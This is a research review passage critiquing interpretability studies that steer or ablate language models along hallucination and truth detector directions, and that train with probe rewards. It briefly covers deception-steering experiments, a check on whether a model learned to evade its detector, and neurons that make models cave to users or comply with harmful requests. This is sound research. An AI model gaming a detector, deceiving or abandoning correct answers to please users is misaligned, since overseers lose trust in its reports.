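Ablation tests whether the model needs whatever varies along the detector's direction, w. Patching keeps the states more realistic because the new value along w comes from a real run. Steering can push a state far outside its natural range, and an effect seen there may nearly vanish at strengths that stay within the range, as Che and Li found with known-entity features.

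Any large enough change to a state will disturb the model, so researchers need to compare the effect of a change along w with the effect of adding a random vector of the same length. Ablating a random direction is too weak a control. In a model with 3,584 numbers per state, a random direction typically accounts for only about a sixtieth of a state's length, so removing it changes almost nothing.

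Comparing against one random vector isn't enough either, because the effects of random vectors can vary widely. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tries to steer models away from deception. Without steering, the model had a fabrication score of 6.2. At the strongest setting, six random directions produced scores from 3.1 to 11.8, and one of the paper's deception directions produced 3.7, which is inside that range. At a third of that strength, the same deception direction lowered the score to 1.0, while the random directions produced scores from 4.5 to 7.0.

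Strong steering also has side effects. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) steered models towards wrong answers and found that hallucinations in their reasoning generally became more common as steering strength increased. A steering experiment in mathematics could therefore produce errors just by damaging the model's ability to reason.

### Why a detector's weights are a poor guide to its effects

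In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) started with a direction that separates true statements from false ones in Gemma-2-9B with an AUROC of 0.98. They instructed the model to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. Removing the direction at layer 20 flipped 18% of the answers between "True" and "False", so the model uses something along that direction.

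They then broke the direction down into sparse autoencoder features and ranked the features twice, once by alignment with the probe's direction and once by gradient, which estimates how much a small change in a feature would shift the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings. The table shows the effect of removing 16 features at a time.

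| Features removed | Answers flipped | Change in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 5% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 6% |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% | 40% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The features most aligned with the probe had a fairly small effect on the answers. But the features that contribute most to the probe's readings, accounting for how active each feature is, flipped more answers than any other set. The title is therefore slightly too strong. The experiment shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to what the model uses, mainly because they don't reflect how active each feature is.

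The random control is weak because most of an autoencoder's features are inactive on any given text, so removing 16 at random removes almost nothing. The comparison between the first two rows is more convincing. Removing the most aligned features took away 13.9% of the state's length but flipped only half as many answers as removing the features high in both rankings, which took away 5.7%.

The flips also went mostly one way. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the features high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features affect how readily the model says "True", but this doesn't show that they represent what is true.

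Guo and colleagues found the same gap in four models on eleven tasks, including recalling capitals and adding numbers. They removed one feature at a time and compared the effect on the answer's probability with two predictions. Gradients correctly predicted the sign of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and a linear probe did so in 17 to 35%. The probe's figures are low partly because a prediction of no effect counted as a miss. Many of the features were active only at earlier tokens, where the probe couldn't detect them.

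They also prove a more general limit. Running a model on ordinary text shows only how it responds to the variation in that text. If an intervention moves the model's states in some other direction, no statistic computed from the original states and outputs, including a detector's AUROC, can determine its effect.

### Fewer hallucinations, more repetition

In *A Single Direction of Truth*, O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025) steered a model along a hallucination detector's direction and counted the hallucinations. Their detector uses a separate model, the observer, which reads a source text followed by a sentence that may be unfaithful to it. A linear probe scores the observer's hidden state at the final full stop. GPT-4.1 produced the training data by rewriting sentences in news summaries, either faithfully or with an invented detail.

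The probe had F1 scores of 0.99 and 0.97 on two sets of news articles, but a new probe that the team trained for 2,000 short stories scored only 0.75. The last sentence of each story may contradict the rest, as when a bald man goes for a haircut. Since the new probe was trained for these stories, its lower score suggests that logical contradictions are harder to detect, not that the probe failed to transfer. If half the endings are contradictions, flagging every story would give an F1 of 0.67, so 0.75 is a modest result. The team did test transfer between the two news sets, and the probe lost little accuracy.

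For the steering test, the team trained a probe on layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B and added a multiple of the probe's direction once, at the start of each news summary. GPT-4.1 judged 128 summaries at each strength. At a strength of +60, the hallucination rate was 86% and the repetition rate was below 5%. At −60, the hallucination rate was 35%, but the repetition rate was 84%.

The intervention does change what the model writes, but the direction may have more to do with novelty than with whether the article supports a claim. A repetitive summary makes few new claims, so it has few chances to hallucinate. When the team ran a similar probe on a million passages of ordinary text, the lowest-scoring ones were consistently repetitive. Novelty and hallucination also go together in the training data, where invented details are always new and faithful sentences restate the article. The paper also describes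 no control with random directions, so some of the effect could come from the size of the push rather than its direction.

The paper also traces the detector's score to components of the model by multiplying each component's output by the gradient of the score. For a layer-10 probe on Gemma-2-9B, the multilayer perceptrons in layers 7 and 8 raised the score and the one in layer 9 lowered it, for both news and stories. No attention heads had a consistent effect. O'Neill and colleagues call this a circuit for tracking hallucinations. But they used the gradient of the probe's score, so the result concerns which components affect the detector's score rather than how the model generates text. They also analysed only the 100 highest-scoring texts from each dataset, and faithful texts might produce the same pattern.

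### Neurons that affect compliance

In *H-Neurons*, the original study of hallucination neurons, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers to each of many trivia questions and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. They then used a sparse classifier to select the neurons whose activity best predicted the wrong answers. Vaddi and Vaddi later extended this work to other domains.

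To intervene, they multiplied the activity of these neurons by a factor between 0, which silences them, and 3. They then measured how often six models did each of the following:

- answered a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers
- accepted a false statement in a text supplied with the question
- abandoned a correct answer after the user said "I don't think that's right"
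- complied with a harmful request

All four behaviors generally became more common as the factor increased, though not always smoothly. Gemma-3-4B, for example, gave in to users more often at first and then less often. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons represent a general tendency to comply, which makes a model answer even when it lacks the knowledge to.

They selected the neurons for predicting wrong trivia answers, but scaling them changed something much broader. They don't report how scaling affects the rate of wrong answers to ordinary factual questions, so the experiment doesn't show that silencing the neurons reduces the mistakes used to find them. They compared their detector with one built on random neurons, but they don't describe scaling random neurons as a control.

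Silencing the neurons could also do harm. A model that ignores false statements in a supplied text may ignore true ones as well, and it has to follow a document to summarize it. Gao and colleagues limited one side effect by choosing the set of neurons partly for how well the model still answered trivia with them silenced. They still conclude that simple suppression isn't enough, because any method has to balance reducing hallucinations against keeping the model helpful.

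### Training a model with probe scores

The best evidence that acting on a detector's scores can reduce errors comes from *Features as Rewards*, which changes Gemma-3-12B's weights instead of editing its hidden states. When probes flag a claim in one of the model's long answers, the model must keep, retract or correct it. Two other probes score the retractions and corrections, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring ones more likely. During training, these probes run on a frozen copy of the original model, so the model being trained can't improve its scores by changing its own hidden states.

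To measure the results, Gemini searched the web and counted the unsupported claims in answers to 999 test prompts. The averages over three runs are:

| Model | Unsupported claims per answer |
|---|---|
| Original | 17.5 |
| Original, with corrections inserted when the probe fires | 13.0 |
| Trained | 15.8 |
| Trained, with corrections inserted when the probe fires | 9.6 |

The paper's headline result is a 58% reduction, which includes credit for claims that the model later corrected or retracted. Training alone accounts for 10 percentage points of it. Most of the rest comes from inserting corrections into the answer, which seems to make the model more careful afterward.

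Training reduced the errors themselves, not just the detector's scores. If the model had learned to evade the detector, the detector would have missed a growing share of the unsupported claims, but it caught 62% of them before training and 61% after. The trained model also made as many checkable claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it didn't reduce its errors by becoming vague. However, the measurement isn't fully independent, because Gemini both graded the final answers and labelled the probes' training data, using the same instructions. Any systematic mistake in its labels would affect both the training and the evaluation. The team checked over 500 examples by hand, but a different grader for the final answers would have been better.

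The trained model also gave up correct claims much too readily. When the detector wrongly flagged a correct claim, the original model kept it in 29 to 44% of cases, while the fully trained model almost never did. This is unsurprising, because keeping a claim never earned a reward. The detector raises about one false alarm per answer, so the model withdraws or changes roughly one correct claim in each answer. In about 3% of answers, a mistaken correction derailed the rest of the answer. In one, the model was explaining a Supreme Court case and then wrote that it wasn't familiar with any case of that name.

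Mathematics scores hardly changed, from 72.3% to 73.0% on GSM8K and from 23.3% to 23.0% on MATH, but these results don't rule out some transfer. The tests used the trained model without inserted corrections, a setup that had reduced factual errors by only 10%. The same reduction on GSM8K would have raised the score by 2.8 points, which is hard to detect when each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The MATH result is even less informative. Gemma's published score is 83.8%, so most of the failures probably come from the way the test was run.

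### What a successful intervention leaves open

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Steering makes it more cautious, so it withholds 25 of the 40 wrong answers and 10 of the correct ones. The error rate among the answers it still gives falls from 40% to 23%, but the model hasn't corrected any of its wrong answers. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-entity feature works in a similar way, reducing made-up answers by making the model refuse. Any test of steering should therefore count right, wrong and withheld answers separately.

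Directions also overlap. If the detector's direction has a cosine of 0.5 with a direction for caution, steering 10 units along the detector's direction also moves the state 5 units along the caution direction, and that smaller push could cause the entire effect.

Steering along a direction doesn't show what the direction represents, even if it almost always changes the output as intended. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that steering along truth directions reversed models' true-or-false labels in almost all cases, with Qwen as the main exception. A direction that only made a model prefer the word "true" would have the same effect.

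Uncertainty is the most important alternative on mathematics tasks. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (Liu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) compares two established steering methods, ITI and TruthX, with a new one. The established methods use supervised probes to find a direction for truthfulness and apply the same push at every token. The new method uses no truth labels. At each token, it measures how closely the hidden state aligns with the output vector of the most likely next word, then moves the state slightly to increase the alignment, which in effect makes the model more confident. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two mathematics datasets.

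| Steering | GSM8K, Llama 1B | GSM8K, Qwen 3B | AQuA, Llama 1B | AQuA, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.2 | 79.9 | 37.8 | 54.7 |
| ITI | 35.6 | 80.9 | 37.8 | 57.1 |
| TruthX | 34.9 | 80.1 | 36.2 | 55.1 |
| Towards confidence | 36.2 | 81.0 | 39.4 | 55.1 |

Liu and colleagues emphasize that their method improves on the unsteered model every time, but the gains are small. On AQuA, they come to four of 254 questions for Llama and one for Qwen. The similarity between the methods matters more here, because nothing in these results suggests that the truthfulness directions do anything in mathematics that extra confidence can't.

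### Why a null result is weak evidence

A direction can also represent lack of support without having any measurable effect. In Guo and colleagues' two-number example, the model holds two copies of the information but uses only one, so removing the other changes nothing. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) found that sparse classifiers pick neurons out of correlated clusters, which makes this problem likely. If researchers silence the chosen neurons, the rest of the cluster can still provide the same information.

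Timing also limits what steering can do. When a detector flags the date "2002", it uses a hidden state that the model computed after choosing those tokens. That state could represent the date as unsupported, but it can affect only what comes next. Steering at that token might produce a later hedge or retraction, but it wouldn't change the date.

A model may also lack the knowledge to correct its mistake. Simhi and colleagues' steering corrected far fewer mistakes when the model had never learned the answer, since steering can't supply a missing fact such as a birth year. In other cases the model has the information, but it doesn't reach the output. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) argues that models can represent which of two events causes the other while their yes-or-no answers fail to express it.

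Finally, Ying and colleagues may have pushed in the wrong direction. Pushing along δ, the difference between the class averages and the direction in which LEACE moves the states, might have an effect even if pushing along w has none. For all these reasons, the tiny steering effects they found provide little evidence about whether a general representation of truth exists.

### Steering mathematics with a direction from names

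The most direct test would fit a direction on invented entities, use it to steer a model doing mathematics, and compare the result with steering along directions for uncertainty and caution. No one seems to have run this test. Liu and colleagues come closest, but they compared confidence with truthfulness directions rather than a direction for invented entities, and they had no direction for caution. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (2025) applied a steering direction from one dataset to two others, with a random vector of equal length as a control, but all three datasets were mathematical.

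Researchers could build all three directions from the model's average hidden states at the same layer. The entity direction would be the average for invented entities minus the average for real ones, using only long answers so that no labels marking trivia answers right or wrong are used to build it. The uncertainty direction would compare questions with high and low semantic entropy, and the caution direction would compare prompts the model declines with similar prompts it answers.

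Before trying mathematics, researchers should check that steering along the entity direction changes how often the model invents things in biographies. If it doesn't, a null result on mathematics would mean little. They would then steer in both directions along each vector, at strengths within the natural range, and repeat the experiment with perhaps 20 random vectors of the same length. Finally, they would steer along the part of the entity direction perpendicular to the other two.

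| Result in mathematics | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| The perpendicular part turns wrong answers into right ones, and random vectors do not | The model uses something common to names and sums besides uncertainty and caution |
| Accuracy changes, but not with the perpendicular part alone | Uncertainty or caution accounts for the effect |
| The model gives fewer answers, and no more of them are right | Caution |
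| Biographies change but mathematics does not | The detector may succeed on mathematics by reading something the model does not use there |

The shared-representation account doesn't predict whether pushing along the direction will increase or reduce errors. If the direction acts as a warning, pushing towards "unsupported" could make the model recheck its work and reduce errors. If it is part of what leads the model to invent things, the same push would increase errors, as it did for the summaries in O'Neill and colleagues' study. Either result would be evidence that the model uses the direction, provided that random vectors don't have a similar effect.

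The test would need more than the 500 problems that Obeso and colleagues used. If steering changes whether the answer is right on 10% of the problems, the net change in accuracy over 500 problems has a standard error of √(0.1/500), or about 1.4 percentage points. Gains of one or two points, which Liu and colleagues mostly found, would be hard to tell from chance. With 2,000 problems, the standard error would fall to about 0.7 points.
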